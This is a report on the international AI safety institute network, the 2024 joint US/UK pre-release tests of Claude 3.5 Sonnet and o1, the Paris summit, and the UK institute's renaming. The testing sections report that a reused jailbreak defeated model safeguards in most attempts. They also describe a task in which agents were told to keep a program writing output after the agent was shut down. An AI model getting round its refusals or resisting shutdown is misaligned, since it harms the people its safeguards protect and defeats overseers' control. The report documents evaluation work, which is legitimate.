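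Inclusivity therefore passed from the summit into the Network's stated scope. It may also have influenced a pilot exercise that autumn. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* reports that the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a benchmark in fourteen languages for the exercise.

### The new institutes

The table covers the bodies that nine other governments had founded, designated or sent to the Network by early 2025.

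| Jurisdiction | Date | Host body | Main functions | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Office) | January 2024 | European Commission | Evaluating general-purpose models, enforcing the AI Act | Can demand information, test models and impose fines, with these powers due to phase in during 2025 and 2026 |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Evaluation methods, standards, guidance | None |
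| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Testing, safer model design, research on AI-made content | None |
| Canada | November 2024 | Federal industry department | Research, partly through outside scientists | None |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Evaluation, policy research, technical research | None |
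| India | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | Research shared among universities and other partners | None |
| France | Announced January 2025 | Defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Coordinating evaluation at existing public bodies | None |
| Australia | No institute yet | Federal industry department | Policy work, representation in the Network | None as an AI tester |
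| Kenya | No institute yet | National government | Representation in the Network | None as an AI tester |

Outside the EU, governments followed Britain in choosing an adviser without enforcement powers, but did not match its budget. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years. France asked four existing organisations, including its cybersecurity agency, to work together rather than create a new legal entity. Unusually, South Korea gave its institute a statutory basis, through an AI law that its parliament passed in December 2024.

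The summits seem to have influenced when governments acted more than whether they did. The EU and Japan moved before Seoul, and Canada had promised its institute in April. Singapore designated its centre on the summit's second day. South Korea, the host, pledged an institute at the summit and opened it six months later, in the week after the San Francisco meeting. France and India, which co-chaired the Paris summit of February 2025, announced theirs within two weeks of it, by which time a host without an institute would have looked odd.

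### Testing agreements in Washington and a promised law in London

When the Seoul summit opened, the UK institute was still struggling to get access to models before their release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April Politico report that three of four major developers had not yet provided the access they had agreed to at Bletchley. Anthropic then let the UK institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark mentioned the test in a post that appears in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

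On 29 August the US institute announced its own testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each memorandum set terms for the institute's access to the company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and each company would also research how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. TechRepublic noted that the memoranda were not legally binding.

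The August agreements owed more to domestic politics than to the Seoul summit. NIST presented them as building on Biden's executive order and developers' promises to his administration, and did not mention either summit. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) reported that California's legislators were about to vote on a broad AI bill. A voluntary federal arrangement helped companies that preferred national oversight to state laws. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that day that it was important that such testing happen at the national level. California's governor vetoed the bill a month later.

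The summits had a more indirect influence. In April the British and American governments had agreed to develop tests together, which TechRepublic traced to the commitments made at Bletchley. The agreement let the two institutes divide up work on the same model, but they still needed the developer's permission.

The new Labour government in London planned to make that permission less important. In its manifesto of June 2024, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. After winning the election, it repeated the aim in the King's Speech of 17 July, which set out its legislative plans, but did not list an AI bill. On 6 November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that a bill would follow within the next year. The bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the UK institute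 into an arm's-length body, funded by ministers but run at some distance from them.

Kyle's plan would have made the institute less dependent on developers and harder for ministers to redirect. Three months after his speech, Kyle redirected the institute himself and renamed it. The bill did not appear within the promised year.

### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The US and UK institutes first published joint results on 19 November 2024, the day before the San Francisco meeting. They had tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet during a limited period before its release on 22 October. They shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the release but published results only four weeks after it (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Black-box access would have been enough for the tests they described.

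For many tasks, the testers ran the model as an agent. Their software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of its earlier steps. The model reasoned and then proposed a command, which the software ran in an isolated virtual environment. The software added the result to the record and sent everything back to the model. This continued until the model finished or reached a limit. Staff practised on a separate set of tasks and fixed faulty prompts and tools before the full tests.

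The tests covered four domains. In biology, the US institute used more than 1,100 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public set about practical research. When given software tools, the model did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. It matched them on reading tables and was significantly weaker on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures. The UK institute withheld its biology results.

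Each cyber test was a puzzle in which the model had to break into a system to find a hidden string of text. It had ten attempts at each puzzle, and one success was enough. The UK institute set 47 puzzles, 32 of them private so that the answers were unlikely to be in the model's training data. The model solved 90% of those that a technically skilled person without security training should manage, and 36% of those suited to an apprentice with one to three years' experience. The best earlier model solved 82% and 29%. The gap at the apprentice level was a single puzzle, because there were only 14. All the models failed the three puzzles that required more experience.

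The US institute used 40 public puzzles from professional-level competitions. The upgraded model solved 13 and OpenAI's o1-preview solved 14. No model solved any of the 16 puzzles that had taken the first successful human team more than 75 minutes.

British testers also tried helping the model when it got stuck. In one puzzle, it consistently found two of three security flaws but could not exploit the crucial one, even with hints. In another, the testers gave it the correct strategy and an outline of the code, but it still failed to write a working attack.

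In the third domain, software and AI development, the US institute asked the model to improve nine machine learning systems. A score of 0% meant no improvement on the starting system, and 100% meant matching the best human result. The upgraded model averaged 57%. The best earlier model scored 48% in the report's summary and 46% in its detailed results. The institute found no statistically significant improvement over the earlier model. The UK institute's tasks ranged from web research that takes a person minutes to a data-processing problem that takes an expert about six hours.

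The fourth domain, safeguards, produced the clearest results. The UK institute reused a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, that it had tuned on the previous version of Sonnet. On one public set of harmful requests, the upgraded model complied with 78% on a single attempt and 98% within five attempts. A simple template aimed at agents raised compliance with harmful tasks from 13% to 84%. The jailbreak did not make the model noticeably worse at difficult science questions, so an attacker would still have had a capable assistant. The institute concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Both institutes noted that other developers' models had similar weaknesses.

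### The joint test of o1

OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, on 5 December 2024. The institutes had tested an early version that lacked some of the safety measures planned for release. Their tests covered the same domains except safeguards, perhaps because attacks on unfinished safeguards would have revealed little about the finished product. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published the results on 18 December. OpenAI mentioned the tests in its safety report on o1 but did not include the findings.

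The US institute got more help from other agencies this time. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. Testers adjusted their prompts and added ways to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. These faults may explain some of its weaker results. On a set of tasks with deliberately buggy tools, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 73% for its predecessor, o1-preview.

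| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best model compared with it | o1 | Best model compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber puzzles | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: cyber, non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: cyber, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine learning systems | 57% | 46% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
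| UK: machine learning | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The one notable advance was in the American cyber test. The o1 model solved every puzzle that any other model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had. On the British puzzles it was no better than the upgraded Sonnet. (The report's summary gives o1's score at apprentice level as 46%, but the detailed results and NIST's overview both give 36%.)

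The biology results for o1 were broadly similar to those for earlier models. The US institute also checked whether the multiple-choice format inflated the models' scores. It rewrote 200 sequence questions so that the model had to produce its own answer, and scores generally fell. Some of that drop came from strict marking, with graders counting 380 as wrong, for example, when the right answer was 379.

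One British task was relevant to loss of control. The agent had to ensure that a program would write a particular value to a file after the agent was shut down, even if an adversary tried to prevent it. The o1 model succeeded in 11% of attempts and the upgraded Sonnet in 21%. Because the testers told the models to do this, the results measure ability and don't show whether a model would resist shutdown without being told to.

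### Using the tests as a baseline

The institutes said that neither set of results showed whether a model was safe or suitable for release. They had limited time, tried few agent designs, and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. Users with more time would probably get better results from the models. The UK institute also rated difficulty on a six-level scale and had no cyber puzzles at the top two levels, which represent the skills of nation states.

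The scores are also hard to compare with later ones. Between the two reports, the US institute raised the limit on its machine learning tasks from 60 messages to 100 and doubled the number of attempts. The upgraded Sonnet's average fell from 57% to 49%, and the June version's fell from 46% to 30%, though neither model had changed. On the British apprentice puzzles, the upgraded Sonnet's score rose from 36% to 46% when the number of puzzles fell from 14 to 13. Measuring progress since 2024 would require running the old models again under the new conditions.

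The models are now outdated. Epoch AI's *o1* page shows that o1 ranked first of 86 tracked models at its release and has since fallen to 124th of 248.

The subjects the institutes tested are a better baseline than the scores. Neither joint test covered bias, political persuasion or other effects on society, although the UK institute had a team working on societal impacts. With limited time before a release, both institutes gave priority to misuse and to skills that could speed up AI development. They put a lot of effort into cyber capabilities, which ministers had not mentioned in Seoul. The UK institute had also consulted the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on a private set of requests for help with crimes such as fraud. All of this happened before either government renamed its institute.

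## The Paris summit puts action and investment first, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the third summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The French dropped "safety" from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. It was much bigger than the earlier two, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The Seoul hosts had added innovation and inclusivity to a safety agenda, but in Paris safety was part of one of five themes.

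### Why France wanted "action"

Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy on AI, explained the choice in an interview quoted in Neuillé's *From Safety To Action* (2025). She said that talk of safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and that this held people back. After two summits, the organisers also wanted to show that governments were "not just meeting to meet". Their five themes were public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust, where the aim was to build on a scientific consensus about safety and security, according to Akin's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*.

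President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to promote France to investors. In his speech closing the first day, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), he announced €109 billion of private investment, French and foreign. Most of it would go to data centres, and the United Arab Emirates would supply €30 billion to €50 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025). By comparison, the national auditor, the Cour des comptes (2025), estimated that the state had spent €1.3 billion on the first phase of its AI strategy.

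Macron's main selling point was electricity. Most of France's power is nuclear, and he said the country had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before. Playing on Donald Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill", he said that in France it was "plug, baby, plug". France had 35 sites ready for data centres, and Macron promised to approve projects as quickly as the country had rebuilt Notre-Dame.

He also promoted French AI companies, above all Mistral AI, a developer valued at more than $6 billion. He welcomed its new agreement with Peugeot and Citroën and urged European firms to "buy European". His government had already defended Mistral during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, when France, Germany and Italy tried to loosen the rules. Neuillé recalls the argument that the Act could be lethal for the company. Mistral supports open-source models, and the Paris statement favours "open AI models" and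 warns against "market concentration". Both positions suited Mistral as a challenger to larger American companies, but they also appealed to countries with no leading developer of their own.

The wider agenda produced a few concrete projects. Governments and other partners launched a platform to support public-interest AI, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and planned a network of observatories on jobs. The French government also listed among the results a tool comparing the energy performance of more than 200 models and a new security ranking of AI systems, meant to guide choices in high-risk settings.

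### The Paris statement beside the Bletchley Declaration

The table compares the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, as the Prime Minister of Canada published it, with the UK government's text of the Bletchley Declaration. The counts exclude titles and lists of countries.

| Number of mentions | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety" | 12 | 4 |
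| "Frontier" | 8 | 0 |
| Testing or evaluation | 4 | 0 |
| AI safety institutes | 0 | 0 |
| "Sustainable" | 3 | 6 |
| "Inclusive" | 6 | 4 |

The Paris text is more than a quarter shorter and uses "safety" only half as often relative to its length. Two of the four mentions refer to Bletchley and Seoul. The others are in a list of subjects for "global reflection" and in a sentence on the need for "advancing Trust and Safety". At Bletchley, governments had warned of potentially catastrophic harm from misuse and loss of control, but in Paris they named neither. The only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity".

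Word counts are a crude measure. In the last row, "inclusive" appears more often in the Bletchley declaration than in the Paris one, although critics attacked the Bletchley summit for excluding people.

Neither text mentions AI safety institutes. On that subject, the Paris statement was a step back from Seoul, where leaders had endorsed the institutes by name. Ministers at Seoul had also hoped to present proposals at the French summit on when a model's risks become severe, but the Paris statement contains no such thresholds and no plan to set any. Its signatories only "note the voluntary commitments" that companies had made. They gave more attention to the United Nations, reaffirming plans for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it.

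### Who signed and who refused

The Canadian list of signatories has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission (CSIS counted 61 signatories). China, India, Japan and every EU member signed. Six of the 28 original Bletchley countries are missing from the list: the US, the UK, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye. Eight of the Network's ten members signed, but the US and the UK, which refused, had its best-established institutes.

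The British government explained in a short statement why it had not signed. It "agreed with much of the Leaders' Declaration" but thought the text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated the statement almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords five months later. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

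Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to see what the UK government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The government's security complaint was about an omission, and the word "security" is indeed absent from the Paris text. The Bletchley Declaration does not contain the phrase "national security" either, but governments there had singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. A note on Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits the statement to civil uses of AI, as at previous summits. That would explain why the statement omits weapons systems, but not why it omits criminal misuse of commercial chatbots.

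Many observers suspected that Britain was following Washington. Downing Street denied it: "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest." Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, thought strategic alignment with the US partly explained the refusal, along with a British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Pleasing Washington may well have been a motive, but the security argument also reflected an existing concern. The government's institute had tested for misuse from the start, and ministers put "Security" in its name days after the summit.

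The US did not explain its refusal, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS cited reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance gave the fullest public account of the administration's position in a speech on 11 February. He told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

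He said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also said that AI had to stay free of "ideological bias" and censorship, and that it should create jobs for American workers instead of replacing them. He added that restricting AI would unfairly favour established companies, and that the US would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology firms.

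Some of what Vance said was close to the statement he would not sign, which also favours competition and good jobs. The two European laws he criticised by name, the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, deal with online content and personal data and have little to do with testing frontier models. He rejected safety as the purpose of international meetings on AI, but that left open what his administration would do with its own testers. CSIS heard widespread rumours in Paris that the US institute would soon drop "safety" from its name.

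The speech came too late to affect the statement, which EU governments had approved on 6 February, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025). Macron wanted less red tape but still defended regulation, telling the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward."

### Safety work outside the main hall

The first full International AI Safety Report came out a week before the summit. Governments had agreed at Bletchley to support the report, with Yoshua Bengio as chair, and more than a hundred people contributed to it. Bengio spent the summit going from one side event to another to discuss its findings. About 100 side events took place over ten days, some of them on loss of control, and AI safety institutes were among the participants. The leaders did not mention the report in their statement.

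The safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were also due. CSIS found that many companies had kept the promise, but none presented its framework in Paris. They launched products instead, which made sense at an event designed to attract investors, but it meant that nobody asked them in front of heads of government whether the frameworks were any good.

China responded to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute by announcing a body that works differently from the British and American institutes.

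### INESIA, France's own institute

France launched its institute, INESIA (Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle), on 31 January 2025, ten days before the summit. LNE (2025), the national measurement laboratory and a member of INESIA, translates the name as the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. The French *sécurité* can mean either safety or security, so it matters less than it might seem that France had "security" in its institute's name two weeks before Britain did. Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* used another French word, *sûreté*, for the safety institutes in Britain, the US and Singapore.

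Institut Montaigne, a think tank, had been recommending something similar since April 2023, and complained after Bletchley that France was falling behind. AEGE's *Bulletin de veille cyber* (2025) presented INESIA as a consequence of the Seoul Declaration. The declaration may have helped, but the idea was older, and the launch date suggests that the Paris summit had more influence on the timing.

INESIA is made up of four organisations that already existed: LNE; ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency; Inria, the computer science research institute; and PEReN, a government team that specialises in digital regulation. LNE alone had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, including language software and robots. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise lead the institute jointly, so the same testers work under both national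 security and industrial policy officials.

INESIA's three missions are to evaluate the reliability and performance of models, to make advanced models secure, and to support regulation. The third mission includes helping to apply the EU's AI Act, whereas the British and American institutes had no such law to help apply. Ministers also expected INESIA to encourage people to use AI. Clara Chappaz, the minister responsible, said it would let everyone "use AI in confidence", according to Indiplomacy. The government's strategy paper, *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025), also presented it as a source of trust and called it a first in Europe, although Britain had opened its institute more than a year earlier.

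INESIA took much longer than the UK institute to show results. On 7 December 2026 it presented work on four subjects: cyberattacks, AI agents, sensitive biological and chemical knowledge, and information manipulation. The work on information manipulation involved measuring models' positions on narratives in public debate, according to ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*. ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on cyber evaluation the same day. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) treated the day's publications as the institute's first. Inria had also started a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating AI that autumn, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026).

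The four subjects do not include jobs, energy use or market concentration, the issues France had added to the summit's agenda. The work on cyber, agents, biology and chemistry resembles what the British and American institutes were testing in 2024. Information manipulation is closer to the Paris statement, but a defence secretariat worried about foreign interference would obviously be interested in it too. The choice of who would run INESIA seems to have shaped its testing more than the summit did.

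### The dispute over the agenda

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, had urged countries not to sign a statement it considered vague and unambitious. Both complained that models had become far more capable since Bletchley and that leaders had responded by talking about accelerating progress.

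Tasioulas and colleagues, who work on AI ethics at Oxford, also wrote of a missed opportunity, but they meant that the leading democracies had failed to agree on how to regulate AI. They welcomed the shift away from "AI safety" because they thought talk of existential threats had crowded out discussion of human rights, sustainability and work.

They held that an agenda built around frontier risks had left out most of the harms people already experienced and most of the world's countries. This is the best answer to the safety campaigners, and it is convincing about harms. The Bletchley signatories had planned joint work only on frontier risks and said little about AI's effects on workers or its energy use.

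Paris widened international participation less than the totals suggest. It had 58 national signatories to Bletchley's original 28, but 21 of the additional ones were EU members, which the EU had already represented at Bletchley. Outside the EU, the number rose from 22 to 31. African signatories went from three to seven, with South Africa, Morocco, Senegal and Djibouti joining Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. This was a real but modest gain, and the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, signed at Bletchley but not in Paris.

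France did not have to choose between a broad agenda and safety, since ministers in Seoul had covered innovation and inclusivity and still written six paragraphs on safety. The wider agenda also got little in exchange for the reduced focus on safety. Before the summit, more than 100 civil society groups had demanded limits on AI's use of computing power and an end to fossil fuels, according to Homo Digitalis' *We sign a common CSO statement for the AI Summit*. Leaders agreed to share knowledge about AI and energy but made no substantial commitments.

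### What the summit changed for institutes

The Paris signatories gave institutes no new task, money or access to models, and took none away. The summit's clearest direct effect was to give France a deadline for creating INESIA, an institute its own experts had wanted for almost two years. A less visible effect was that the institutes lost a possible tool when the governments left the plan for agreed risk thresholds out of their joint statement.

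Most of the apparent change of direction in Paris had begun elsewhere. Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI three weeks earlier, and Macron had defended Mistral against European regulation long before he hosted the summit. The Trump administration would have been very unlikely to sign a statement that said more about safety, but Britain might have signed one that covered the misuse risks its institute was already testing for. For the institutes in London and Washington, the refusals to sign were mainly a warning of how their governments now wanted to talk about AI.

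The institutes also had reason to worry that the summits, which had given governments deadlines, might end. India was expected to host the next one, but some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for no more summits so that governments could concentrate on the UN and other existing bodies.

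## The UK institute changes its name from safety to security, February 2025

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. He announced a new team and new partners and named two subjects the institute would not work on, but insisted that its work "won't change".

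The government explained the name change four times in ten days. The first explanation was a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, from the same day, covered more ground. On 24 February Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee on science and technology, and made a written statement to Parliament. The four texts differ on some important points, and people who had seen only the press release misjudged what the institute would still do.

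### What Kyle added

The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Ministers were already planning to outlaw AI tools optimised for making images of child abuse. Kyle said in Munich that reports of AI-made child abuse material online had quadrupled in a year. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, on scientific capabilities with both civilian and military uses. Its other partners would include the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research.

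Some of this work predated the announcement. The director of GCHQ had advised the institute's predecessor since 2023, and the institute had already consulted the Home Office on test questions about crime. The press release described the defence partnership in the future tense, but ten days later Kyle told Onwurah that the institute's scientists "collaborate closely" with the laboratory.

In Munich Kyle also said he wanted the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", an instruction that was not in the press release. Open models had been within the institute's scope since 2023, so only the country of origin was new. He probably had Chinese models in mind, since earlier in the speech he had cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of sudden innovation. The institute could test many of these without the developer's permission, because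 anyone can download an open model. In an ITN interview reported by Brooksl, Kyle said "we're now starting to test models from around the world", which is hard to reconcile with a promise that the work wouldn't change.

Kyle said he could not discuss these results publicly but would share them with allies. In 2023 the UK government had promised to make the institute's work "available to the world", although it always intended to hold back sensitive findings.

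None of the four texts gave the institute a new budget, more staff overall or any legal power. Kyle also did not mention in them the AI bill he had promised three months earlier.

### The wording on bias, speech and control

| Subject | Press release, 14 February | Munich speech, 14 February | Letter, 24 February | Written statement, 24 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and freedom of speech | Institute "will not focus on" them | Staff "are not deciding what counts as bias" or looking into speech | Institute "will not focus on issues such as" these | Its work "doesn't centre on" them |
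| Who handles bias instead | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Other work in Kyle's department | Other work in Kyle's department |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Would be "catastrophic" | Risks may come "from the models themselves" | Risks may come "from the models themselves" |
| Continuity | Work "won't change" | Name matches what people would expect | Name "better reflects" the focus | Name reflects priorities the team "always focussed on" |
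| Models from any country | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On 24 February, Kyle used the phrase "will not focus on" in a letter and "doesn't centre on" in a written statement. The first sounds like an instruction about the future, while the second describes the present and leaves room for some work on bias. A researcher who wanted to repeat the institute's experiment on biased career advice would probably have thought that the letter ruled it out but the statement might allow it.

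The press release did not mention loss of control, which caused more confusion. Meyer (2025) wrote in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on "AI running amok". But Kyle said in the speech that the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced AI "must be avoided at all costs". A later AI Security Institute job advert, *Criminal Misuse Research Scientist*, also included loss of control among the institute's subjects.

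### How much work on bias there was to drop

The institute had worked on bias mostly in its early days. In the 2023 founding paper, ministers placed bias under societal impacts and suggested developing techniques to check training data for it. One of the three case studies AISI published in February 2024 was about bias, but AISI said then that its next studies of society would concentrate on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning how models affect people's minds and beliefs.

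By October 2024 the institute's summary of its priorities no longer mentioned bias. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* still included societal impacts, but its examples were whether models could manipulate people's beliefs and whether their advice was safe. The institute had chosen its subjects by looking for the greatest potential harm and for areas where government had special expertise, such as national security. By its first anniversary a month later, the institute had evaluated 16 models and said it concentrated on "the gravest of risks". "Impacts on society" came last in its list of five test areas.

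The institute's grants for outside researchers suggested the opposite. In May 2024 ministers announced a programme to "broaden the Institute's remit" to AI's effects on society, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. Applications opened in October, with up to £200,000 for each project. The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* suggested topics in ten sectors. Social bias came up in two of them, in transport planning and in emergency services, where AI might misallocate help and reinforce existing prejudice. Meyer cited these topics as proof that the institute had dealt with bias. They show that it was willing to pay for such research, but most of the suggestions covered other problems, such as market manipulation or hospitals and courts relying too heavily on AI.

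None of these publications made freedom of speech a priority. The closest subjects were disinformation and manipulation, which the institute studied as things a model might do, without judging what people should be allowed to say.

Kyle was therefore right that bias was not central to the institute's work by 2025. His claim is weaker for societal impacts as a whole, which remained one of the institute's main areas throughout 2024. Less than a year before the renaming, ministers had planned to expand that work.

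### The crime team and its origins

The criminal misuse team, which Kyle announced in Munich with a partner in government, grew out of the institute's societal impacts work. Four months earlier, the institute reported in *Early lessons* that its societal impacts team had begun to consider criminal misuse and "social destabilisation". The job advert names Christopher Summerfield, who already ran the societal impacts research, as the new team's leader.

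The team's method is similar to the one the institute uses in its work on weapons. According to the AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, researchers first identify the stages of a crime at which AI could help most, for example by automating a scam so that it reaches many more victims. They then measure how much help models provide. Because criminals use realistic audio, video and images to impersonate people, the tests cover these as well as text. In Munich, Kyle gave the example of a gang that mimicked bank officials on a live video call and stole $25 million. Specialists also play the part of criminals using a model, and the team searches anonymised records of real use for signs of abuse. The team planned to test consumer apps built on AI models as well as the models themselves.

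In July, five months after the launch, the institute was still advertising for a research engineer and someone to lead the criminal misuse work, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). The vacancies suggest that the institute was hiring new people as well as reassigning existing employees. Without staffing figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the older research on society lost people.

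The institute's stated scope now included more kinds of crime but no longer included bias, which explains why trade publications described the same announcement in opposite ways. MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) reported a "broadened role" that now included fraud and child sexual abuse material. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* reported "a significant shift" away from ethical issues.

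### Critics and the government's replies

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who had also questioned the refusal to sign in Paris, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the renamed institute's scope. He welcomed action on crime but said the government had committed to tackling a range of harms through the institute and now had no clear plan for them, according to Say, in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. He also cited the International AI Safety Report, which had found that AI systems can amplify social and political biases and cause discrimination, one of its main findings. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the rebranding "disappointing", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards* (2025).

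Kyle replied ten days later, in the letter and the written statement. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce discrimination, and through work on AI assurance, meaning ways of checking that AI systems are trustworthy. The department had therefore not abandoned the subject, but Kyle did not fully answer Birtwistle. He did not say whether either programme would test frontier models for bias, and the institute was the part of government with early access to those models.

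Both men appealed to public opinion without giving any figures. Kyle said the new name matched what most people would expect of such an institute, and Birtwistle said the narrower focus was out of step with what the public wanted.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, objected on security grounds. Khlaaf (2025), its chief AI scientist, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defence. She argued that these models bring their own dangers, since attackers can exploit their weaknesses and extract sensitive training data. She welcomed the possibility that the UK institute would investigate these dangers, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would lead to the systems being declared safe before they were ready.

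Khlaaf's criticism is harder to dismiss by pointing to the institute's record, because evaluating a model for military use differs from testing whether it can help a criminal. A military evaluation requires knowing how the armed forces will use the system, what data it will hold and what happens when it fails. Kyle spoke only of assessing what the models could do. Nothing in his four texts shows that the institute would certify systems for the armed forces, and its founders had ruled out certifying anything as safe.

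The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) raised a problem with the word "security", which usually implies an attacker, while "safety" covers harm in general, as in aviation. An AI system may escape its operators' control without an attacker being involved. Kyle kept loss of control as a subject for the institute anyway, but a future minister who wanted to drop it could now argue that it did not belong in a security institute.

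The change raised doubts abroad about cooperation. In *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, written for a publication in Singapore, Thian asked what would become of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Singapore had signed its own AI safety agreement with Britain only three months earlier.

### Why the government changed the name

Many observers thought Kyle was trying to please Donald Trump. Meyer described a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with the president. MacKenzie, in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, connected the change with Vice President JD Vance's attack in Paris on AI safety efforts. The strongest evidence is that Kyle ruled out work on freedom of speech, which the institute was not doing anyway. Three days earlier, Vance had complained about ideological bias and censorship, almost exactly the two subjects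 Kyle ruled out. Kyle also praised American companies for taking security risks seriously.

The delay to the promised AI law fits the same pattern. Anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers would not publish a bill before the summer because they wanted to please the Trump administration (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). Onwurah's committee asked the science minister whether American criticism of European regulation had caused the delay. The department replied that it still intended to legislate and was refining its proposals.

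Some evidence also counts against this explanation. Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", yet Kyle warned of catastrophe in part of his speech and quoted Yoshua Bengio's safety report in support. Kyle was not copying the American institute, which kept "safety" in its name until June. He may have been thinking of American companies as much as of the president. They gave the institute access voluntarily, and they would have been glad to hear that it would not judge their chatbots' politics and that testing was "not a barrier to market access".

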